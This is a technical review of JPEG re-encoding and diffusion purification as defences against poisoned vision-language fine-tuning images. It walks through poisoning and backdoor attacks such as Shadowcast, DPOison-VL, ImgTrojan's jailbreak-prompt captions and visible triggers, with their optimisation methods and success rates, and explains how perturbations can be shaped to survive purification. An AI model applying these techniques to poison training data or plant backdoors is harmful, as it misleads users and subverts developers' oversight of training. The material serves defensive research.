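# JPEG compression and diffusion denoising of training images as a defence against poisoned vision-language fine-tuning

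## Pixel-level poisons in vision-language fine-tuning data

JPEG compression and diffusion denoising are two ways of cleaning training images when someone may have tampered with the pixels. JPEG compression is lossy, and saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Diffusion denoising, also known as diffusion purification, adds random noise to an image and then uses a pretrained image-generating model to remove it. Both methods are meant to destroy changes too small for a person to see while preserving the picture.

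Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers often fine-tune them on images from the open web or from outside contributors. Anyone who can add a few altered images to this data may be able to change how the fine-tuned model answers. A pixel-level poison is a training image with a small change optimised for this purpose.

### How a VLM learns from images

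A VLM has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into feature vectors, the connector translates those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model produces the answer. *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how software resizes the image and cuts it into patches, the encoder and connector process the patches, and the results go into one sequence with the words of the user's question. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

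Visual instruction tuning is the fine-tuning step that teaches a VLM to follow requests about images. Each training example holds an image $x$, an instruction $t$ and a target answer $y$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x, t),$$

which means making each token of the target answer more probable, given the image, the instruction and the tokens before it.

*ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a common two-stage training process. Developers first train only the connector, on a large number of captioned images. They then do visual instruction tuning, which updates the connector and the language model but leaves the vision encoder frozen. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) also treats freezing the encoder as common practice. To save memory, many developers also freeze the language model's original weights and train low-rank adapters (LoRA),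 small matrices added alongside them.

The frozen encoder makes an attacker's work much easier. If the victim starts from an open model, the attacker can download the same encoder and compute in advance the features an image will produce, because fine-tuning does not change them.

### Feature collision: Shadowcast

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was the first poisoning attack on VLMs to exploit this. The attacker picks an original concept, which will appear in users' photos, and a destination concept, which the model should describe instead. In the main example, the original concept is Donald Trump and the destination concept is Joe Biden.

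The attacker takes a photo of Biden, $x_d$, and a photo of Trump, $x_o$, and searches for a poison image $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p} \; \lVert F(x_p) - F(x_o) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_d \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

$F$ is the vision encoder, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Xu and colleagues set it to 8/255, so each red, green or blue value can change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. They search using projected gradient descent. Each step calculates how to change the pixel values so that the image's features move closer to those of the Trump photo, makes a small change in that direction, and brings any value that has exceeded the budget back within it. After 2,000 steps, the image still looks like the Biden photo, but the encoder gives it features close to those of the Trump photo. Xu and colleagues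 took this technique, called feature collision, from earlier attacks on image classifiers.

Xu and colleagues had a VLM describe the clean Biden photo and a language model rewrite the description so that it named Biden clearly. A reviewer who checks the finished pair sees a picture of Biden with a matching text and finds nothing to correct. But the language model inside the VLM receives features instead of pixels, and these features resemble Trump's. Training therefore teaches it to associate Trump-like features with Biden's name. When a user later uploads an ordinary, unaltered photo of Trump and asks who it is, they get the answer "Joe Biden". The attack therefore affects people who are using the model normally.

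A clean-label poison is one whose text correctly describes what a person sees in the image. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes Shadowcast, because Shadowcast's attacker writes the captions and cannot poison an existing image-text pair by changing only the image. Needing to write the captions limits who can mount the attack, but it makes little difference to someone inspecting the data, since the captions still describe the images correctly.

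Xu and colleagues tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. They trained it with a frozen encoder and LoRA on 3,500 clean image-description pairs plus 5 to 200 poisons, then measured the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the trained model gives the output the attacker wanted. For this task, the attack succeeded if the model's answer about an unseen photo of Trump mentioned Biden and not Trump. The success rate exceeded 60% with around 30 poisons, under 1% of the data, and 95% with more than about 50. In a second task, passing off a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel light, it reached 80% with the same number of poisons. Scores on two standard question-answering benchmarks barely changed, so routine testing would probably not have alerted the developer.

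These figures come from one fairly small training set, and the attack does not always work in other settings. In *BackdoorVLM*, Shadowcast scored 0% on both VLMs tested when the task was to make the model call a car a banana, with about 1% poison among 20,000 clean examples. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to Shadowcast being suited to swaps between similar things, such as one politician for another. That is plausible, but the set-up also differed in that the benchmark trained all the language model's weights instead of adapters and ran half as many optimisation steps per poison. The result matters for judging defences because any defence will look good against an attack that fails without one.

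### Gradient alignment: DPOison-VL

Many VLMs are further trained on comparisons between answers, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example holds an image, a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) showed that an attacker can poison this stage by altering only the images.

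Every comparison in the poison set is correct. For the identity task, the image is a photo of Biden, the chosen answer names Biden and the rejected answer names Trump. The poisoned example differs from a clean example only in its pixels, by at most 8/255.

The attacker's aim is to lower the model's preference for the correct answer on clean photos of Trump. Jian and Yang express this preference as a margin $T$: the model's log-probability score for the correct answer minus its score for the attacker's answer, averaged over a set of Trump photos. A negative margin means that the model now prefers "Biden". Ideally the attacker would choose the pixel changes that leave $T$ lowest at the end of training, but that would mean differentiating through the whole training run, which costs too much. Jian and Yang approximate the run by a single step of size $\eta$ from the starting weights $\theta_0$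 to new weights $\theta'$:

$$T(\theta') \approx T(\theta_0) - \eta \, \langle g_t, \; g_c + g_p \rangle.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the margin, $g_c$ the gradient of the training loss on clean data and $g_p$ the gradient of the training loss on the poisons. The pixel changes affect only $g_p$, so the attacker adjusts the pixels until $g_p$ points in the same direction as $g_t$, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A training step that fits the poisons then also lowers the margin. Finally, the attacker ranks the candidates and keeps those that should lower the margin most.

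In feature collision, the attacker tries to make the encoder represent one image like another. Gradient alignment targets an image's effect on the model's weights during training, so the attacker needs the full starting model, not just its encoder. This is not a major obstacle with open-weight models.

Jian and Yang mixed their poisons into 12,283 clean comparisons and trained with LoRA for two epochs. A 2% poisoning rate is roughly 246 comparisons. The table gives attack success rates in percent on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open VLM, with no defence.

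| Poison | Trump named as Biden (2% poison) | Red light called green (2%) | Red car called blue (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOison-VL | 79.8 | 98.0 | 66.5 |
| Chosen and rejected answers swapped | 83.8 | 98.5 | 64.0 |
| Feature collision | 12.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Random pixel changes within the same budget | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The bottom row is the most useful for a defender. Correct comparisons with random pixel changes have almost no effect, so the attack depends on the particular optimised pattern. DPOison-VL is also about as effective as swapping the answers, a much cruder attack that an annotator could catch by reading them. Feature collision, which was strong in Shadowcast's own test, hardly works here.

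Larger models are not reliably safer. Qwen3-VL-8B resisted the traffic-light attack better than the smaller model but was more vulnerable on car colour, and an attack that presents junk food as healthy succeeded against it 87% of the time with 2% poison and 98% with 5%. When Jian and Yang reused poisons made for the 2B model against three other VLMs, success fell to between 12.5% and 59%, still well above the near-zero rates for the same comparisons with unaltered images.

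### Which poisons depend on fine pixel detail

Shadowcast and DPOison-VL both depend entirely on a faint pattern spread over the image. Removing the pattern leaves a correct training example. Several other attacks on VLMs do not have this weakness.

To plant a visible trigger, an attacker puts a mark on some training images and pairs them with a chosen answer, so that the model gives this answer whenever the mark appears. *BackdoorVLM* includes a small square of noise pasted onto the image and a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image at 20% strength. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the blended picture made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer in 97.3% of cases, while the square never did; at 5%, the square reached 99%. Marks like these are much stronger than a change of 8/255, and compression or denoising mild enough to keep the photo usable will probably leave them recognisable too. A trigger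 may also lie in meaning instead of a pixel pattern, as in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), which leaves these defences no pattern to remove.

In CBV, Guo and colleagues use a diffusion model to redraw the most important region of an image so that it takes on features of an image with a trigger. They leave the caption unchanged, and the attack success rate exceeds 80%. Changes inside the redrawn region are not limited to a small pixel budget, so the attack need not depend on fine detail. A diffusion purifier may well leave much of the poison in place, since the region already looks like a diffusion model's output.

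ImgTrojan, by Tao and colleagues, replaces the captions of ordinary pictures with jailbreak prompts, texts written to make a model ignore its safety rules, and leaves the pictures unchanged. The trained model learns to recall the prompt when it receives the picture. An attacker then shows it the picture, asks for a description, and follows up with a harmful request. With 92 poisoned captions among 9,198 training images, the better of two prompts succeeded 83.5% of the time, and a single poisoned caption was enough for 60%. Training only the connector produced a much weaker effect than training the middle layers of the language model, which suggests that the association forms mostly in the language model. Cleaning the images cannot stop this attack, because the harmful material is in the captions.

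Protective poisons use the same faint perturbations as Shadowcast, but owners add them to their own images so that a model trained on them learns little. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) protects personal photos with perturbations of at most 8/255 that push each photo's features towards the opposite of their original position, leaving captions unchanged. After fine-tuning on unprotected photos and texts that name the people in them, LLaVA-1.5 could identify the person in 94% of test cases. This fell to 2.14% when every photo was protected, but only to about 51% when 80% were, so the method needs nearly full coverage. In this work the attacker is the person training the model, so "attack success" has the reverse of its usual meaning and purification is the attacker's tool.

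Zhao and colleagues protect data in another way, by choosing perturbations that make the training examples too easy to fit. The model then relies on the perturbation as a shortcut and does badly on clean images. They also add a short trigger to the text, which image processing cannot remove. Experiments on protective poisons are still informative for defending against malicious ones, because they test small optimised perturbations in real VLM training.

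### Where the defence sits in the pipeline

After collecting the data, the trainer runs every image, clean or poisoned, through JPEG compression or a diffusion purifier and trains on the results. The defence does not change captions, questions or preference labels. Miao and colleagues applied both treatments before LoRA training and found that each partly undid their protection.

The main advantage of purification is that nobody has to find the poisons first, which looks hard. Jian and Yang tried three filters that flag images with unusual features. When the best of them flagged 5% of the data, it caught 4.9% of the poisons, about as many as random selection would. When it flagged 10%, it caught 12.9%. If purification works on a Shadowcast poison, the image's features move back towards Biden's, and the pair becomes a clean example that the trainer can keep.

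Purification also changes every clean image, including any small print in it. The trainer does not learn whether the dataset contained poisons, or whether an attacker anticipated the purification and optimised some of them to survive it, as Xu and colleagues did with JPEG.

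## How JPEG re-encoding removes or keeps a perturbation

JPEG stores the fine detail of an image much less precisely than its broad areas of light and dark. Re-encoding a poisoned image therefore tends to remove a perturbation that is weak and fine-grained. If the attacker uses a coarser pattern within the same limit on pixel changes, much of it remains after re-encoding.

The use of JPEG as a defence comes from work on image classifiers. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, observed that almost all image classification datasets consist of JPEG files, and that an optimised perturbation probably moves an image away from anything JPEG would produce. Compressing the image again might move it back. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio independently tested JPEG on perturbed images at about the same time. Both groups altered images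 shown to a trained classifier, so neither tested poisoned training data.

### From pixels to rounded coefficients

JPEG software first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, $Y$, and two colour values, $C_b$ and $C_r$. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) gives the conversion:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$
$$C_b = -0.1687R - 0.3313G + 0.5B + 128$$
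$$C_r = 0.5R - 0.4187G - 0.0813B + 128$$

Adding 8 to each of red, green and blue raises the brightness by 8 and leaves the colour values unchanged. If a perturbation changes the three channels independently, part of it goes into the colour values, which JPEG compresses more heavily.

The next step is chroma subsampling. The software keeps brightness at full resolution but usually halves the width and height of the two colour channels, commonly by averaging each 2 by 2 group of pixels. Averaging four independent random changes halves their typical size, so a colour pattern that flips from pixel to pixel loses much of its strength, while a faint tint over a larger area keeps most of it.

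The software then subtracts 128 from every value and divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8. In the JPEG standard of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, this grid always starts at the top left corner of the image. Each block goes through the discrete cosine transform, which turns its 64 values $s_{xy}$ into 64 coefficients $c_{uv}$:

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{4} C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7} \sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{xy} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

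$C_0$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, and $C_u$ and $C_v$ are 1 for all other frequencies. The coefficient $c_{00}$ is 8 times the average value of the block. Each of the other 63 coefficients measures how strongly the block resembles a particular wave pattern, from a single slow change across the block to something close to a checkerboard. The transform itself loses no information, because its inverse recovers the block. It is also linear, so the coefficients of a poisoned block are those of the clean block plus those of the perturbation.

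Most of the loss comes from quantisation. The software divides each coefficient by a step size $\Delta_{uv}$, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. Decoding multiplies it by the step again:

$$\hat{c}_{uv} = \Delta_{uv} \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{c_{uv}}{\Delta_{uv}}\right)$$

The decoder then inverts the transform, adds 128, limits the values to the range 0 to 255, enlarges the colour channels and converts the image back to red, green and blue. A perturbation vanishes from a coefficient if the poisoned value rounds to the same number as the clean one. Otherwise the two values differ by one or more whole quantisation steps, which may be larger than the change the attacker made.

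The quality setting determines the steps. Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file from the widely used libjpeg software, contains one standard table of 64 entries for brightness and another for colour. It multiplies both by a percentage $s$ that depends on the quality $q$:

$$s = \begin{cases} 5000/q & \text{if } q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & \text{if } q \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

Quality 50 uses the standard quantization tables unchanged. In the brightness table, the entry for the block average is 16 and the entry for the highest frequency is 99. Quality 75 (the libjpeg default) roughly halves the standard entries, and quality 25 doubles them. The software rounds the scaled entries to whole numbers and limits them to the range 1 to 255.

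### A random pattern at quality 75 and quality 25

Suppose a perturbation raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by 8, at random and independently. The transform preserves the sum of the squared values and, on average, spreads a random pattern evenly over the 64 coefficients. Each coefficient therefore changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8.

Suppose also that the clean coefficients are whole multiples of the quantisation step. Re-encoding then keeps a change only if it exceeds half a step. The table shows how often this happens, assuming the changes are normally distributed.

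| Brightness coefficient | Step at quality 75 | Change comes through | Step at quality 25 | Change comes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block average | 8 | 62% | 32 | 5% |
| Lowest horizontal frequency | 6 | 71% | 22 | 17% |
| A middle frequency ($u = v = 3$) | 15 | 35% | 58 | under 0.1% |
| Highest frequency | 50 | 0.2% | 198 | practically never |

On average, about 14 of a block's 64 coefficients change at quality 75, nearly all of them at low frequencies, and about 1 changes at quality 25. Re-encoding at quality 75 therefore removes most of the fine grain but leaves a blotchy remainder, while quality 25 removes nearly all of the perturbation.

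Random colour noise is less likely to survive. Independent changes of 8 in red, green and blue alter each colour value by about 5 on average, and by about 2.5 after subsampling. The smallest colour step at quality 75 is 9, so rounding removes almost all of the noise.

### The same budget in a coarser pattern

If the perturbation instead raises the brightness of every pixel in the block by 8, no pixel changes by more than before, and the total of the squared changes is the same. But the whole change now goes into one coefficient, $c_{00}$, which rises by 64. That is exactly 8 steps at quality 75 and exactly 2 at quality 25, so the shift survives both settings unchanged. It rounds to zero only at quality 6 or below, where few photos would still be useful for training.

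A uniform shift in one block changes its brightness only slightly, which would hardly mislead a model. But an attacker can brighten some blocks and darken others to draw a coarse pattern over the whole image. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) shows that optimised perturbations can take a similar form. It describes a poison that protects someone's photos against people who fine-tune an image generator on them. The poison's energy lies mainly in the low and middle frequencies, and its structure remains recognisable after compression at quality 75 and 50.

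A perturbation does not have to be low-frequency to survive either. A checkerboard of plus and minus 8 is the finest pattern a block can hold, and it puts about 52 into the highest-frequency coefficient. At quality 75, the quantization step for that coefficient is 50, so the value rounds to one step and the pattern survives, but quality 25 removes it. Random noise is easy to remove partly because it is fine-grained and partly because it spreads its energy thinly over all 64 coefficients. An attacker who concentrates the energy in a few coefficients can get a perturbation of any frequency past a moderate quality setting.

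### Clean values between quantisation points

The assumption that clean coefficients sit on quantisation points is convenient but often false. Let $r$ be the distance from a clean coefficient to the nearest quantisation point, and $d$ the change due to the perturbation. Rounding is certain to undo the change, whichever direction it takes, only if

$$|d| < \frac{\Delta}{2} - |r|.$$

A tiny change can make a coefficient near the boundary between two quantisation points round to the other point. If clean values are equally likely to lie anywhere between two points, a change of 8 against a step of 50 has a 16% chance of moving the result by 50, and otherwise JPEG removes it, so the average effect is still 8. Under this assumption, rounding adds noise but does not remove the perturbation on average, and a model that adds up weak evidence from many blocks could still respond to it.

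The assumption that clean coefficients lie near quantisation points is reasonable for fine detail in smooth areas of photographs, because most high-frequency coefficients of natural images are close to zero, which is a quantisation point. It is poor for block averages and other low frequencies, whose clean values can fall anywhere. It is also poor in busy textures and around lettering, where high-frequency coefficients are strong.

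### Images that were already JPEGs

The assumption is most accurate when the attacker started from an ordinary JPEG photo, altered the decoded pixels and saved the result in a lossless format such as PNG. The clean coefficients then differ from the original file's quantisation points only by small errors from rounding the pixels. Re-encoding with the same table leaves the clean part of the image almost unchanged and rounds away any part of the perturbation too small to move a coefficient by half a quantisation step.

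This works only if the block grid and quantisation steps match those of the original compression. Cropping a few pixels from the left or top edge shifts the grid, and resizing destroys the alignment. A different quality setting moves the quantisation points. If the original step was 8 and the new one is 12, a clean coefficient of 8 lies only 2 away from the boundary between 0 and 12, and a small perturbation can push it across. Web images come in many sizes and quality settings, so one fixed setting will not match most of them.

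Re-encoding is a weaker defence if the attacker delivers the poisoned image as a JPEG. The values in that file are already rounded to quantisation points, so re-encoding at the same quality leaves whatever remains of the perturbation nearly intact. The attacker can also check the compressed file before releasing it. To remove more of the perturbation, the trainer has to use coarser quantisation steps than the attacker did.

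There is some evidence of this from classifier training. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) applied JPEG to poisoned traffic-sign images that had already gone through lossy compression. One attack adapted to compression succeeded in 100% of cases without the added JPEG step, 96.6% with it at quality 90, 88.9% at quality 75 and 73.3% at quality 50. At quality 50, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.1% to 90.0%. These numbers do not carry over directly to Shadowcast, because this attack relies on a trigger and may survive JPEG better than a Shadowcast perturbation.

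### Resizing before or after re-encoding

VLM software often shrinks images before they reach the vision encoder. The trainer can re-encode the images before or after this step, and the same quality setting has very different effects in the two cases.

If a stored image is four times as wide and four times as high as the vision encoder's input, an attacker changes one input pixel by changing a 4 by 4 patch of the stored image. A pattern that resembles random pixel noise at the input size therefore consists of 4 by 4 patches at full size, each raised or lowered by 8. Each 8 by 8 JPEG block holds four of these patches, so its average coefficient changes by 0, 32 or 64, which are whole multiples of the quality 25 step of 32. The next few low-frequency coefficients also usually change by more than half a step. As a result, much of the pattern survives compression at quality 25 and remains when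 the image is shrunk for the vision encoder.

If the trainer shrinks the image first, each patch becomes a single pixel and the perturbation becomes the random pattern from the worked example. At quality 25, only about 1 coefficient in 64 then changes. Re-encoding at the size the model will use is clearly better for this kind of perturbation, but each block then covers a larger part of the scene, so JPEG also removes more of the picture's own detail, including small lettering. The order matters less for models that read images at close to their original size.

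Downscaling can be a strong defence on its own against attackers who did not expect it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested this on images perturbed at inference, using a shopping agent built on the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B. To make the agent choose a particular product, they altered its photo by up to 64 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, eight times the usual budget. They altered one photo per page. They then imitated a website's processing by halving the photo's width and height, compressing it at quality 75 and enlarging it again.

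At least one of five low-frequency perturbations worked on 41 of 60 pages without resizing and compression, but on only 2 of 60 with them. Perturbations optimised to withstand such processing worked on 37 pages without it and 31 with it. So low-frequency perturbations are not guaranteed to survive, even with a large perturbation budget. Because the experiment applied resizing and compression together, it does not show how much each contributed.

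### Measurements on real perturbations

The worked examples use artificial patterns, and optimised perturbations may behave differently. Dziugaite and colleagues perturbed ImageNet images by 1, 5 or 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and re-encoded them at quality 75. They then measured the probability a trained classifier gave to its top label for the clean image. This probability averaged about 0.6 on clean images. A perturbation of 1 lowered it to under 0.15, and JPEG re-encoding raised it back to just over 0.4. JPEG barely helped against perturbations of 5 and 10.

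This is consistent with the size of JPEG's rounding steps. A random pattern of plus or minus 1 gives coefficients a standard deviation of 1, and the smallest brightness step at quality 75 is 5, so the standard deviation is well below half a step. The usual poison budget of 8 lies between the two perturbation sizes at which JPEG barely helped.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether JPEG works simply by adding noise. They took the pixel changes that JPEG had made to each image, shuffled their positions and added them to the perturbed image. The classifier did not recover at all. JPEG's effect therefore depends on where it changes the pixels, which supports the view that rounding partly reverses the perturbation.

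Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, compared pixel changes before and after JPEG compression. Their result comes from textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new object from a handful of photos by training a single new word embedding. They applied six protective poisons to 50 photos of ten objects, with a pixel-change budget of about 16. Before compression, a histogram of the pixel changes had two peaks near the limits of the budget, because the optimisation pushes most pixels as far as it can. After compression at quality 25, the histogram had a single peak near zero and resembled Gaussian noise. This held for all six poisons.

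The histogram alone cannot establish Styborski and colleagues' conclusion that random compression errors have replaced the optimised signal. It shows how large the changes are but not where they are, and after compression it combines what is left of the perturbation with the errors JPEG makes on any clean image. A coarse remnant of the poison could easily be present without visibly altering the bell curve. At a budget of 16, a random pattern would still change about 6 of the 64 brightness coefficients at quality 25, and training on the compressed photos still gave worse results than training on clean ones.

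They also measured high frequencies in the latent, the smaller array of numbers that the image generator's encoder produces from a photo. The latent is closer to what a model receives. In the three poisons they plotted, these frequencies were stronger or weaker than in clean photos, and JPEG brought all three closer to normal. A VLM's vision encoder works differently, so its features may not recover to the same degree.

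Lin and colleagues tested whether the rounding arithmetic predicts which attacks fail. For each perturbed image, they computed the share of brightness coefficients that satisfy $|d| < \Delta/2 - |r|$ and compared it with how often the VLM still answered correctly after JPEG compression at qualities 20, 50 and 75. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, was 0.19 on questions about text in photos and 0.26 on the shopping pages. Both correlations are weak but reliably above zero.

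The predictor ignores colour and misses cases where the perturbation moves a coefficient towards its quantisation point. More importantly, it counts every coefficient equally, whereas an attack may depend on only a few. JPEG could erase 60 of the 64 changes in a block and leave the four that affect the vision encoder. The share of a perturbation that JPEG removes is therefore a poor guide to whether a poison still works. A trainer can only find that out by training on the re-encoded images and testing the resulting model.

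## How diffusion noising and denoising removes or keeps a perturbation

Diffusion purification works well against fine, random-looking perturbations. Like JPEG, it is weaker against coarse ones, which can remain detectable after the added noise has hidden finer detail.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, software adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to ordinary pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy picture. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, over 1,000 steps in the standard design.

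### The DiffPure procedure

A purifier uses only the last part of this process. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the basic method, DiffPure, to clean images before a trained classifier labelled them. It first mixes the image $x$, with pixel values from -1 to 1, with fresh noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, z$$

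The noise level $t$ is how far the image goes through the 1,000 noising steps. As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise grows.

The purifier then runs the learned reverse process from step $t$ back to 0. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, write one reverse step as

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z'$$

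$\epsilon_\phi$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $\beta_t$ is a small number that sets the step size, and $z'$ is a small amount of new noise. $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta$ over all steps up to $t$.

Nobody has to train the diffusion model on perturbed images.

### How much noise covers a perturbation of 8/255

In the standard linear schedule, $\beta_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over the 1,000 steps. With $\tau = t/1000$, this gives almost exactly

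$$\bar\alpha_t = e^{-0.1\tau - 9.95\tau^2}$$

Dividing the noising formula by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ leaves the image at its original strength plus noise with a standard deviation of

$$r_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A perturbation of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, on the scale from -1 to 1. At step 100, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.90 and $r_t$ about 0.34, so the noise on each pixel is more than five times as large as the perturbation. At step 250, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.52 and $r_t$ about 0.95, so the noise is about 15 times as large as the perturbation.

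This comparison holds for single pixels. Across an 8 by 8 block, the independent noise values partly cancel, and at step 100 their average has a standard deviation of only 0.34/8, or about 0.04. If the attacker brightens the whole block by 0.063, the block's average rises by the full 0.063. A pattern that flips at random from pixel to pixel mostly cancels in the average, as the noise does.

| Step | Noise per pixel | Noise averaged over an 8 by 8 block | Width of the square over which noise averages 0.063 |
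|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.006 | under 1 pixel |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5 pixels |
| 150 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 8 pixels |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 15 pixels |
| 400 | 2.03 | 0.25 | 32 pixels |

The last column gives roughly how coarse a pattern must be to show through the noise. At step 400, the noise hides most of the picture's detail, but a patch 32 pixels wide and 8 levels too bright is still about as strong as the noise around it.

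The denoiser then determines whether the perturbation ends up in the output. Photographs contain many broad, slightly brighter or darker areas, so a denoiser trained on photographs tends to keep them, but it replaces fine grain with detail it generates. A faint colour tint over a large area should survive for the same reason, and Nie and colleagues list colour changes among those DiffPure cannot defend against.

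Lin and colleagues measured how much of a coarse (low-frequency) perturbation remains after purification, using the product photos they had perturbed to test a shopping agent at inference. After purification at a fixed level of 400 steps, a median of 62% of the perturbation's energy (the sum of the squared changes) remained in the photo. With a gentler purifier the median was 91%, but the agent still chose the right product on 87.5% of pages, even when each page carried whichever perturbation worked best against it.

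How easily a perturbation can be removed also depends on the image. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) covers a related technique that adds noise to protected artworks and restores them with an upscaling model. Flat-shaded works were easier to clean than heavily textured ones, where the perturbation blends in with the texture.

### What the theory shows

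Nie and colleagues support DiffPure with two theorems. For the first, let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to level $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of perturbed ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how different two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. In the continuous version of the noising process it changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t \| q_t)}{\partial t} = -\frac{1}{2}\beta(t)\, D_F(p_t \| q_t)$$

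The Fisher divergence $D_F$ is the average squared difference between the slopes of the two log-probabilities. It cannot be negative, so adding noise always brings the two distributions closer together until they are the same.

The theorem does not establish how close they are at practical noise levels. If every value in a 256 by 256 colour photo moves by 8/255, the clean and perturbed versions are about 28 apart in Euclidean distance. That gap is about 80 standard deviations of the noise at step 100, and about 29 at step 250. Someone who had both versions could tell almost without error which one had been noised. The noise does not erase the information at these levels, so the perturbation disappears only if the denoiser fails to reproduce it.

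The second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can stray from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert + r_t\, C + \gamma_t\, C_s$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $r_t$ is the relative noise from the worked example and $\gamma_t$ is half the total of $\beta$ up to step $t$. $C$ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and $C_s$ comes from an assumed limit on the network's output. Both $r_t$ and $\gamma_t$ grow with the noise level, so more noise allows more damage to the picture. Nie and colleagues conclude that the best level lies somewhere in between, with enough noise to cover the perturbation and little enough to preserve the content.

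That conclusion is sensible, but the bound is very loose. For the same photo at step 100, the middle term alone exceeds 200, compared with 28 for the perturbation. Because $\lVert \delta \rVert$ stays in the formula at every noise level, the bound can never show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

Diffusion noising and denoising usually moves a perturbed image further from the clean original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) perturbed small CIFAR-10 photos by up to 8/255 and purified them at inference. With standard sampling, the average distance to the clean photo rose from about 1.1 to 3.6. The distance also rose for larger ImageNet photos and with several kinds of attack.

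Liu and Wei's explanation is that the purifier moves clean and perturbed versions of a photo to almost the same new place. When they purified many slightly different copies of one photo with the same random numbers, the spread of the copies shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. This suggests that a VLM would learn roughly the same thing from a purified poison as from the purified clean image, even though neither matches the original. But the shrinkage is an average over random perturbations. Their analysis also indicates that changes that turn one natural-looking image into another largely survive, which is consistent with coarse patterns surviving.

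### Noise level and number of denoising steps

Nie and colleagues added noise up to step 100 for CIFAR-10 photos with perturbations of 8/255, step 150 for ImageNet photos with 4/255, and steps 400 and 500 for face photos with 16/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily as they added more noise, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. A trainer cleaning a dataset cannot easily find the best noise level this way, because testing each level would require training a model and the trainer does not know what the poisons look like.

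The first few steps of noise remove much of a perturbation. Liu and Wei measured how much of a small random perturbation remained after purification with the random numbers held fixed. At step 10, 55% remained, compared with 30% at step 50, 23% at step 100 and 20% at step 150.

One response is to add very little noise many times. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023) introduced GrIDPure, which cleans protective poisons out of photos before someone fine-tunes an image generator on them. In each iteration, GrIDPure lightly noises and denoises the image, then blends the result with the original, which preserves detail but also restores a little of the perturbation. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a typical setting of two rounds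 of 20 iterations, each going only to step 10, with a blending weight of 0.1. The noise in a single iteration is smaller than a perturbation of 8/255, so the method depends on repetition.

The noise level is separate from the number of times the denoising network runs. Nie and colleagues took very small steps, running the network about 100 times for an image noised to step 100, but a purifier can take larger steps and need fewer runs. In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) compared 25 steps with 100 on CIFAR-10. New images generated with a simple solver were much worse at 25 steps, but accuracy on purified attacked images hardly changed, at 88.0% with 25 steps and 89.3% with 100. They suggest that errors build up less in purification because it starts from a lightly noised image rather than pure noise.

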